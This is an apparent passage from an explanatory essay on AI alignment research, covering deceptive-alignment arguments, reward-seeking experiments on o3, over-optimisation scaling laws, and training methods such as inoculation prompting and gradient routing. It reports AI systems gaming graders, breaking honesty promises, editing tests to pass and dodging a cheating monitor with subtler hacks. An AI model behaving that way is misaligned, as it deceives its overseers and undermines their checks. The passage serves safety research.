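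Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't generalise at all. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of training data get new cases wrong, yet trained networks get most new cases right. The reasoning fails because it treats every function as equally probable, when training strongly favours some over others. Belrose and Pope think counting goals makes the same mistake.

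Mingard and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows that counting the possible labellings can badly underestimate how well a network will do. Of the 2^100 ways to label the 100 test digits, only 5,051 contain two mistakes or fewer. If all labellings were equally probable, a network would have about 4 chances in 10^27 of doing that well, but the trained networks made about two mistakes on average.

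Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights, not functions. Many settings produce the same simple function, so counting settings favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks will generalise. He thought the argument for deception survived this correction. Mingard and colleagues estimated this kind of count for digits, but nobody has done it for goals, so his reply preserves the form of the argument but doesn't provide the numbers it needs.

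Those numbers could change the answer completely. Suppose 1,000 goals would all earn a perfect training score, and only one is the intended goal. With equal weights, its probability is 0.1%. If it takes ten fewer bits to describe than each of the others, a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit gives it

1,024 / (1,024 + 999) ≈ 51%

If it takes ten more bits, its probability is about one in a million.

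Deception might take extra bits, since the system needs a goal, a plan and some knowledge of its training. Demski answered that a system that has to predict a world full of people already needs to represent goals and plans, so having a goal of its own may take few extra bits. Shimi asked whether the system would still have to keep track of two goals. Demski thought that systems doing complex work in complex surroundings have to carry such overhead anyway, though neither had a way to measure it.

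In the same discussion, a commenter said that being unable to rule out learned optimisers with bad goals is no reason to expect them, and that somebody has to make a positive case. Demski conceded this and gave a very broad argument. Such optimisers are among the programs that training searches through and would score well, so Demski asked why we wouldn't expect to see them. But an honest system is also among those programs and also scores well. So Belrose and Pope are right that we can infer little from the number of possible bad goals without some knowledge of which goals training tends to produce, but their objection doesn't establish that it tends to produce good ones.

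### Reward-seeking during one training run

Researchers can test for parts of the deceptive pattern without waiting for a treacherous turn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, studied one such part, reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and a reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what they want.

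To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. Their method works like this:

1. They choose a harmless point of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
2. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one style and another authority prefers the opposite. They describe what each authority wants but never how AI models respond.
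3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often each style appears.

If G is the grader, D the other authority and f the style, the basic measure is

R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

where R is the share of answers that use the style. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons they converted the shares to log-odds first, because a share that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

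The researchers added the second authority because an early test failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law on programming style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it followed the law. A change in style after reading about a single authority is therefore weak evidence of whom a model is trying to please. When the researchers used two authorities with conflicting preferences, on short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

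Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to documents in general. The strength of the trend varied by evaluation.

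Another test used honesty instead of programming style. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
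|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the earlier version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the later one. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The later version broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents about an honest grader changed its behaviour much more than the documents about a grader that rewarded finishing. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent, which may have lowered all four figures.

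Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and 86 points in versions of it trained to cheat on programming tests.

These results count against premise 4 because a reward-seeker's mistakes are concentrated where the grader is wrong, or where there is no grader to determine what the model aims for. People tend to be least able to notice mistakes in those cases. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that more varied training data would help as much as it did in CoinRun. Moving the coin separated "reach the coin" from "run right", but a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on any new example the grader marks.

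How much of this harm is added risk depends on what the specification includes. If the specification is only the grader's score, a fully controlled program would also break the promise whenever that raised the score, so the fault would be in the grader. If the specification includes the leadership's written preference for honesty, a controlled program would keep the promise whatever the grader rewarded, and lack of control would account for almost all of the later version's broken promises.

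The study doesn't show that o3 was deceptively aligned. A model may pursue a high score for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and the method counts both as reward-seeking. Only the second kind of model has a reason to wait for a better opportunity. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the programming tasks they tested and admit that the documents may have favoured one authority in ways they didn't notice. The versions they studied also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

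There is evidence that some released models have similar tendencies. Anthropic detected internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model had been using it.

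### Why a general strategy spreads

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as AI companies do more reinforcement learning. They reason that following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so further training makes a model more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it.

Training on many kinds of task could favour a general strategy because a narrow habit is useful in fewer updates. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, shared equally among the kinds of task. With two kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one can be useful in 5,000 updates, and a strategy that helps with both can be useful in all 10,000. With 100 kinds, the narrow habit can be useful in only 100 updates, while a strategy that helps with every kind can still be useful in all 10,000.

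*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related result for language models. Leaving out a correction factor and random noise, the probability p_i of a response changes at each update by

Δp_i = η p_i Σ p_j K_ij A_j

Here η is the step size, A_j measures how well response j did, and K_ij describes how much training on response j affects response i, which may answer a different question. The equation resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. A response becomes more likely if training on other successful responses also favours it, so a correct but unusual method can become less likely.

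Honesty is a general strategy too, since a model can try to do what its developers want in every environment. It scores lower than reward-seeking only where the grader rewards something else. But a small advantage can add up. If faulty grading raises the odds of reward-seeking by 0.1% per update, 10,000 updates multiply them by about 22,000, so odds of 1 to 10,000 would become about 2 to 1. Accurate graders, which are part of the specification, would remove this pressure but not any reward-seeking already present, because honest and reward-seeking models would then get the same score.

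Reinforcement learning can also leave errors where they do harm without producing any such strategy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which an agent usually opens a chest with a key but sometimes has to give up on the key and try something else. Training moved the agent towards the better choice, even though the key had worked in most rewarded games. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. But when training problems seldom called for a switch, training strengthened the agent's existing preference for the familiar tool and left it worse off than it was without training. The agent had no hidden goal, but its mistakes still fell in the rare cases, as in the example with ten expected disasters.

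## When following the specification less exactly is safer

Departing from a specification can also prevent harm if the specification is wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the chance of a catastrophic blackout.

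A fully controlled program that was good enough at maximising this reward would do the same. But a network that first learned from the work of human engineers, and was changed only a little by training on the reward, might still leave safety thresholds alone, as the engineers did. If it did, it would cause less harm than the controlled program, and the added risk would be negative. The earlier sum with invented numbers allowed for this, but it did not show how bad the specification has to be, or how good the network's habits, for this to happen.

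### Measuring over-optimisation

When designers optimise a system for an imperfect measure of what they want, the results often improve for a while and then get worse. This decline is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used another model in place of the people:

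1. They took a reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model.
2. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one.
3. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised a language model for a proxy's score and checked the resulting answers against the gold model.

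One of their two methods of optimisation was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The weights stay the same, but as n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of the model. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues wrote d for its square root and found that the gold score follows

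R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, and the starting model's average score is 0. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score is 2.1 at d = 3, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and returns to zero at d = 10. In general the peak is at d = α/(2β).

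Those values of α and β are only for illustration, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each question. The experiment used up to 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, so the larger samples tested whether it could predict new results.

Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, d(α − β log d). The score declines more gradually after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n.

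Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then choosing answers by proxy score selects equally for quality and for noise. The gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls.

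Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. However, the gold model was correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the errors people sometimes make by preferring an answer that only looks right.

### Later confirmations and corrections

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its rise and fall.

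*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to a proxy's mistakes among the highest-scoring answers. These mistakes do little damage under light optimisation, which seldom selects such answers, but a lot under heavy optimisation.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for the turning point on problems that have right and wrong answers. Suppose the proxy scores of right answers follow a bell curve with average μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. Best-of-n helps at first and then hurts if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

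n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the averages differ by 1, n* is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. If wrong answers don't vary more than right ones, there is no turning point, and choosing from more answers keeps helping. Whether over-optimisation occurs therefore depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much the true reward can improve:

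gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the divergence that designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons give no more information about which answers are best, so more optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. Extra data raises the limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of M. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

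Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to the preferences to reverse about a third of the labels.

### A very capable optimiser

A gold score that falls back to zero is disappointing but not disastrous. Marklund and colleagues argue that disaster becomes likely when an agent is very capable and its objective depends only on outcomes. They compare a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective. The superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to suit its objective, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people.

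They then prove a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective must contain. If V is the lowest acceptable value of the true reward and U is roughly the value an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated objective, the limit in bits is

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/U) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − U))]

where p is now the best chance that a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one particular outcome. The division by p is there because designers can't know in advance which good outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to rank a great many of them correctly. With V = 0.5 and U = 0.01, the bracket comes to about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

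That is a manageable amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect the real amount to be prohibitive because they think describing a single outcome might take terabytes. They also assume that the true rewards of different outcomes, or of different groups of outcomes, are independent. But someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can infer a lot about other disasters, so the theorem probably overstates how much designers must specify.

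Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports restraint. Under a mild condition, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than no optimisation, however little information the designers can convey. But the theorem starts from a policy with no information about the world or people's wishes, so it doesn't show that habits learned from human data would help.

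These results bear directly on whether lacking control adds risk, because the dangerous agent in the theorem is fully controlled, meaning that it finds and carries out whatever its objective ranks highest. Marklund and colleagues note that today's systems often stop training early and then run with fixed weights, so they don't explicitly maximise an objective while in use. They leave open whether such systems are safe.

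### Stopping early on purpose

Designers have long avoided exact optimisation for more ordinary reasons. In the usual form of early stopping, they set some examples aside and measure the network's error on them during training. The error on the training examples keeps falling, but the error on the held-out examples eventually starts to rise, because the network is learning patterns that occur only in its training data. The designers stop training at about that point and accept a higher training error than they could have reached.

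In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski called this the clearest case of preferring a lower-scoring solution because the method that found it gives another reason to trust it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, also interferes with optimisation. If designers wanted the highest-scoring solution, they would change the training method only in ways that raised the score. Demski described the methods they use as similar to search, but with a few "overtly-suboptimal kinks" that people keep because they reduce over-optimisation.

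Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Knowing when to stop is harder if the objective is wrong. Examples set aside from the training data reveal overfitting, but they don't reveal mistakes in the labels because their own labels have the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in true reward because they had the gold model. Designers of real systems see only a proxy score, which keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives them some guidance, but it depends on p, which is hard to estimate for a real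 system.

Early stopping is also a deliberate choice. If designers include closeness to the starting model in the specification, a fully controlled program will stay close to it too, and the loosely trained system loses its advantage. Lacking direct control therefore reduces risk only if the specification is the proxy alone and full control means maximising it without restraint. The experiments are strong evidence against maximising a flawed proxy, but they don't show that designers are better off when they can't choose the program.

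### Loss as a chisel

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't want a system to adopt its training objective as a goal. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A reward or loss changes a network's weights, which makes some behaviour more likely. Nothing in that process requires the network to adopt the reward as a goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, which isn't the aim but gets the dog closer to it.

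One of Turner's examples is a maze with a gold coin at the end. The designer watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the agent appears to touch the coin. An agent that cares about the button has a reason to put a convincing fake video in front of the glass, but an agent that cares about gold coins does not, even though the same fake would fool the designer. Someone who insists that the agent pursue exactly what the button measures therefore has to ensure that nothing can trick the designer into pressing it, and Turner thinks this extra difficulty is unnecessary.

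Turner also points out that people don't simply maximise the reward signals in their brains. A 1986 case report described a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain and found that the current also gave her pleasure. She spent whole days stimulating herself and lost interest in her husband and children. Turner thinks ordinary people love their families because past rewards shaped what they care about without making reward itself the goal. A person under "full control" by their reward system would be more like the patient.

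Hubinger partly agrees with this. In an imagined exchange that Turner wrote and Hubinger accepted as a fair picture of his views, he says the reward doesn't strictly have to be impossible to fool, provided that training really produces an agent that wants gold coins. But he expects designers to need more reward data to rule out an agent that also wants silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception. Whether training finds the right goal is the point in dispute, and the coin example assumes that it has.

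Turner describes the central problem as predicting and controlling how a system generalises from its training. An exact match with the objective may be undesirable, but designers would still want to control which habits the network acquires. Turner did not expect a precise theory of this in time for it to be useful.

### Whether good habits last

The most serious objection to relying on habits from human data is that reinforcement learning may remove them. Aouad and colleagues use a formula that shows how this could happen. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for divergence from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(λ × reward) and rescales the total to 1. A larger λ means heavier optimisation. For any two answers, then,

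new odds = old odds × exp(λ × difference in reward)

Suppose a model has learned from people to ask before taking an irreversible step, and does so 99% of the time. Suppose also that it gets one more point of reward when it skips the question, because it finishes the task sooner.

| Strength of optimisation (λ) | How often the model still asks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

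If asking made no difference to the reward, the odds would stay at 99 to 1 no matter how strong the optimisation was. In this ideal case, training removes only the habits that reduce reward. But those are the habits that protect people from a flawed objective, as when the grid agent could reduce outages by loosening a threshold. Real training is less selective, because changing one answer also affects others.

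The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, the later version was much more willing than the earlier one to break a promise of honesty when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. This is what we would expect from the formula, although the run included no safety training that might have protected the habit of honesty. By contrast, the OpenAI models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned, so much of their earlier good behaviour seems to have survived. And when Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 more training tasks that rewarded admitting defeat, the copy's reasoning became less biased. Reinforcement learning can evidently strengthen a good habit if the designers think to reward it, but the habit is then part of the specification and no longer accidental.

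Turner thought that a sufficiently capable system could prevent further training from changing its values, which would make early and middle training the important stages. Such a system might preserve its values whether they were good or bad.

### Where the sign changes

On the best-of-n curve, the condition for negative added risk is simple. Suppose a fully controlled program optimises the proxy as far as distance F and a loosely trained system gets only as far as L. The loosely trained system earns more true reward if

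L + F > α/β

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the two distances must add up to more than 10 for the system that stops earlier to do better. If the controlled program goes to 8, it scores 1.6. A system that stops at 3 scores higher, at 2.1, but one that stops at 1 scores only 0.9. When the proxy is good, β is small and α/β is large, so following the proxy closely is better unless the optimisation is extreme.

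This comparison measures only how far each system goes in the same direction. To include habits and accidental errors, let s be the share of cases in which the specification is silent or wrong. In those cases, a controlled program does harm at rate h_full and the loosely trained system at rate h_loose. In all other cases, the loosely trained system's departures cause an average harm of e. Then

added risk = (1 − s)e − s(h_full − h_loose)

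which is negative when s/(1 − s) is greater than e/(h_full − h_loose). The table takes e = 0.005, as in the earlier sum, and then a value ten times as high, for a system whose departures do more damage.

| Harm that good habits prevent (h_full − h_loose) | Share of bad cases needed if e = 0.005 | Share needed if e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.4% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 83% |
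| 0 | Never negative | Never negative |

If the habits are strong and the stray errors mild, the added risk is therefore negative even when the specification is only mediocre. If the errors are severe, following the specification less exactly reduces risk only if the specification is bad in a large share of cases.

Greater capability could widen or narrow the gap between h_full and h_loose. If Marklund and colleagues are right, h_full rises with capability, because a better optimiser finds worse ways to satisfy a flawed objective. But if developers gain that capability through more reinforcement learning on the same objective, the training may also weaken the habits that kept h_loose low, until the trained system does nearly as much harm as the controlled one.

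## Experiments that add control and keep the specification fixed

Nobody has measured these rates of harm for a real system, but an experiment could estimate the added risk more directly. Researchers would train the same network twice with the same objective and data, control what it learns in only one of the runs, and compare the harm. They can't fully control what a network learns, but since 2024 they have developed several ways to control part of it, and some of their experiments come close to this test.

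The main difficulty in these experiments is keeping the specification fixed. To stop a network from learning malice, researchers have to specify what counts as malice, and ordinary training doesn't include that information. If the controlled network behaves better, the extra information may be the reason. Researchers can make the comparison fair by training both networks with the same information and changing only how training uses it.

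### Blocking a concept or supplying it

Casademunt and co-authors introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. If h is one of the lists and v is a direction of length 1, then removing the concept gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

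For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Adapters* that the software removes the component along v both when the model computes its answer and when training calculates how to change the weights. Training therefore can't improve the model's score by making more use of the blocked concept.

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers published in the same year, allow the opposite approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to make one from only a plain-language description of a trait. The software collects activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between their averages. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations while it trains on flawed data, and stop adding it when training ends.

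Making a model more malicious during training sounds like a bad idea, but a toy calculation shows why it can work. Suppose that fitting the flawed data takes 5 units of activity in the direction of malice. Let w be the amount that training builds into the weights and s the amount that steering supplies. Training minimises

(w + s − 5)²

Without steering, w rises to 5 and the model is malicious in use. If s is 5, the error is already zero, so w stays at 0 and the model is not malicious when the steering stops. If s is only 3, w rises to 2.

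Riché and colleagues compared both methods with two others in nine fine-tuning experiments. In each, the training data showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. One dataset contained advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without causing emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behavior that can result from training on a narrow set of bad examples. On average, preventative steering balanced wanted and unwanted traits better than concept ablation did. A penalty for moving away from the original model did worst. The results varied a lot between experiments, and the margins of error were wide.

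Both methods depend on somebody choosing a concept, and a written description of an unwanted trait is a form of specification. But one comparison comes close to holding that information fixed. The fourth method, inoculation prompting, adds a short prompt describing the unwanted trait to the training examples, and Riché and colleagues made their steering vectors from the same prompts. Neither inoculation prompting nor steering was clearly better overall. But in three experiments where the prompt couldn't bring out the trait, for instance because the model refused to produce hate speech, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while steering worked in two of the three. Intervening inside the network therefore helped in some cases where adding the same description to the training examples did not.

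### Interfering without information

Riché and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, which uses adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model:

1. They train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait, then freeze it.
2. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on the real task, whose data show both traits.
3. They discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

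The frozen adapter corresponds to s in the toy calculation. For the French experiment, the researchers trained it on 5,000 ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be grossly misaligned. Conversations unrelated to the task worked about as well as closely matched ones.

They then checked whether just any frozen adapter would help. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size did about as well as no intervention in all nine experiments. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals, helped in several experiments but suppressed the unwanted trait significantly less than the right adapter did.

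So interfering with training isn't enough, and most of the benefit depends on telling the software what is unwanted. The 5,000 rewritten conversations are extra specification. To separate the value of that information from the value of control, researchers would have to give an ordinary learner the same conversations as examples of what to avoid. The main comparisons don't include such a learner, so the adapters' success is at least as much evidence for better specification as for better control.

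### A sentence in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting is harder to classify, because it changes only the text that accompanies the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. Ordinarily the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Using "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the same way greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each.

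In November 2025 MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported using the method against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its grading instead of doing the task properly. Learning to reward hack can lead to broader misalignment, such as deception. The new wording presented reward hacking as acceptable, while the rewards stayed the same. According to Riché and colleagues, this cut the broader misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning.

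If the specification includes the training data, it includes the prompts, so the new wording changed the specification. The change could instead be called control, since the rewards stayed the same. Azarbal and co-authors take that view of a related technique, which they describe in their paper's title as working "without modifying the specification". The new wording also changes what a hack is evidence of, because cheating with permission is no more a sign of malice than writing flawed code for a lesson. The original instructions asked for honest work while the rewards reinforced cheating, and the new wording removed that conflict.

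Tan and colleagues' tests of different wordings also point to specification. Mentioning either malice in general or a tendency to write subtly faulty code was enough to prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code. A prompt that closely resembled the second but left out the faults did not prevent it, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the plain instruction to speak Spanish, although the effect was weaker in a similar test with "Alice" and capital letters.

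Recontextualisation, a technique from Azarbal and co-authors, is closer to control. The model makes its attempts under the ordinary prompt, and the software adds the inoculation prompt only when it updates the weights. The model is therefore trained as if it had permission that nobody gave it, which is hard to describe as a statement of what the designers wanted. One practical reason to leave the inoculation prompt out of the attempts is that it can encourage the model to try more of the unwanted strategies.

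If the wording counts as specification, the Anthropic result mostly shows the value of a better specification. Full control could have removed at most the 10–25% of the misalignment that remained with that wording, provided that the tests detected all the misalignment.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

The tests may well have missed some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that several common remedies leave a model well behaved on standard questions but not on prompts that resemble its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3%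 of the time. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the problem either.

Inoculated models had the same weakness. The inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, and so did similarly worded prompts, even some with the opposite meaning, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant," which Riché and colleagues tested. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could bring back misbehaviour in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

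The clearest sign of missing control in the work on prompts is that models don't always understand the training text as people do. A model that did might become malicious when told to be, but would have no reason to when told not to be. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model trained on prompts that contained an invented word. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue, 0.38 with a mention of a sandbox, 0.43 with a simulation and 0.51 with a quarantine. Harmless mentions like these would not have changed the score if the model had understood the boundary as its designers did.

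A prompt's wording also poorly predicts whether it will work as a cue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produced in small Qwen models. The suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when these activations were closer to those in training, and this closeness predicted its return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours, but designers who can read only the prompts evidently lack information about something that affects the outcome.

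Newer versions of inoculation narrow the set of cues that bring out the trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a more selective form. This form leaked less than standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons on prompts that shouldn't bring out the trait, and clearly less in 33. The model still had the trait, though, and in one experiment it scored 90.6 out of 100 for writing in capitals when given the original inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced conditional misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

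Inoculation adapters avoid the problem more thoroughly, because designers remove the adapter before the model is used and no prompt can put it back. Inoculation prompting had created new cues in three experiments, and Riché and colleagues found none in those experiments when they used the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, though they call this weak evidence. Versions of the adapter that preserved more of the wanted trait also brought back some of the cues.

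### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing comes closest to a fair test of control. Ordinary training uses each example to adjust weights throughout the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets designers choose which parts of the network each example can change. The network computes its answers as usual and the objective stays the same, but the designers can later delete a part along with what it has learned.

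Cloud and colleagues tried this on an agent in a five-by-five grid with a diamond square and a ghost square. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond. In some episodes the training software couldn't detect which square the agent had reached, and the agent could observe which episodes these were. An agent trained in the ordinary way received +1 for reaching the diamond or an undetected ghost, and −1 for reaching a detected ghost. It learned to avoid ghosts when the software could detect them and to seek out nearby ghosts when the software couldn't.

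Gradient routing used the episodes with known endings to train two separate modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With endings known for 5% of squares, this method did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many known endings. All the methods used the same kind of labels, so the difference came from how training used them. Cloud and colleagues point out that no reward function could have specified the desired behaviour, because the reward software lacked the necessary information.

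Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Their method, GRAFT, works like this:

1. They add two groups of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard.
2. The model attempts each task with both groups active, and receives the usual reward.
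3. A monitor looks for cheating. If it flags an attempt, training changes only the neurons to be discarded. Otherwise training changes both groups.
4. After training, they delete the second group.

The model played a number game in which it had to reach a target using each of several given numbers exactly once. It returned both a solution and the test that checked the solution, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor caught the crudest form of cheating, a test that always passes, but missed two subtler forms.

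| Training method | Used the monitor? | Attempts that cheated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | No | More than half |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | Yes | About 26% |
| GRAFT without routing | No | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Yes | Almost none |

With the penalty, the model stopped cheating in the way the monitor could catch and learned to remove the rule about using each number once. Anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. When cheating was impossible, the GRAFT model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

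GRAFT, unlike the penalty, also had a set of ordinary programming problems, on which the model trained using only the neurons that would be kept. Leaving these problems out made no significant difference in the number game. Without them, GRAFT and the penalty had the same tasks, rewards and monitor, and differed only in how they used the monitor's verdict. This is good evidence that control over learning can reduce harm without a better description of what people want. It does depend on the assumption that the cheating the monitor catches and the cheating it misses will end up in the same place in the network or compete with each other.

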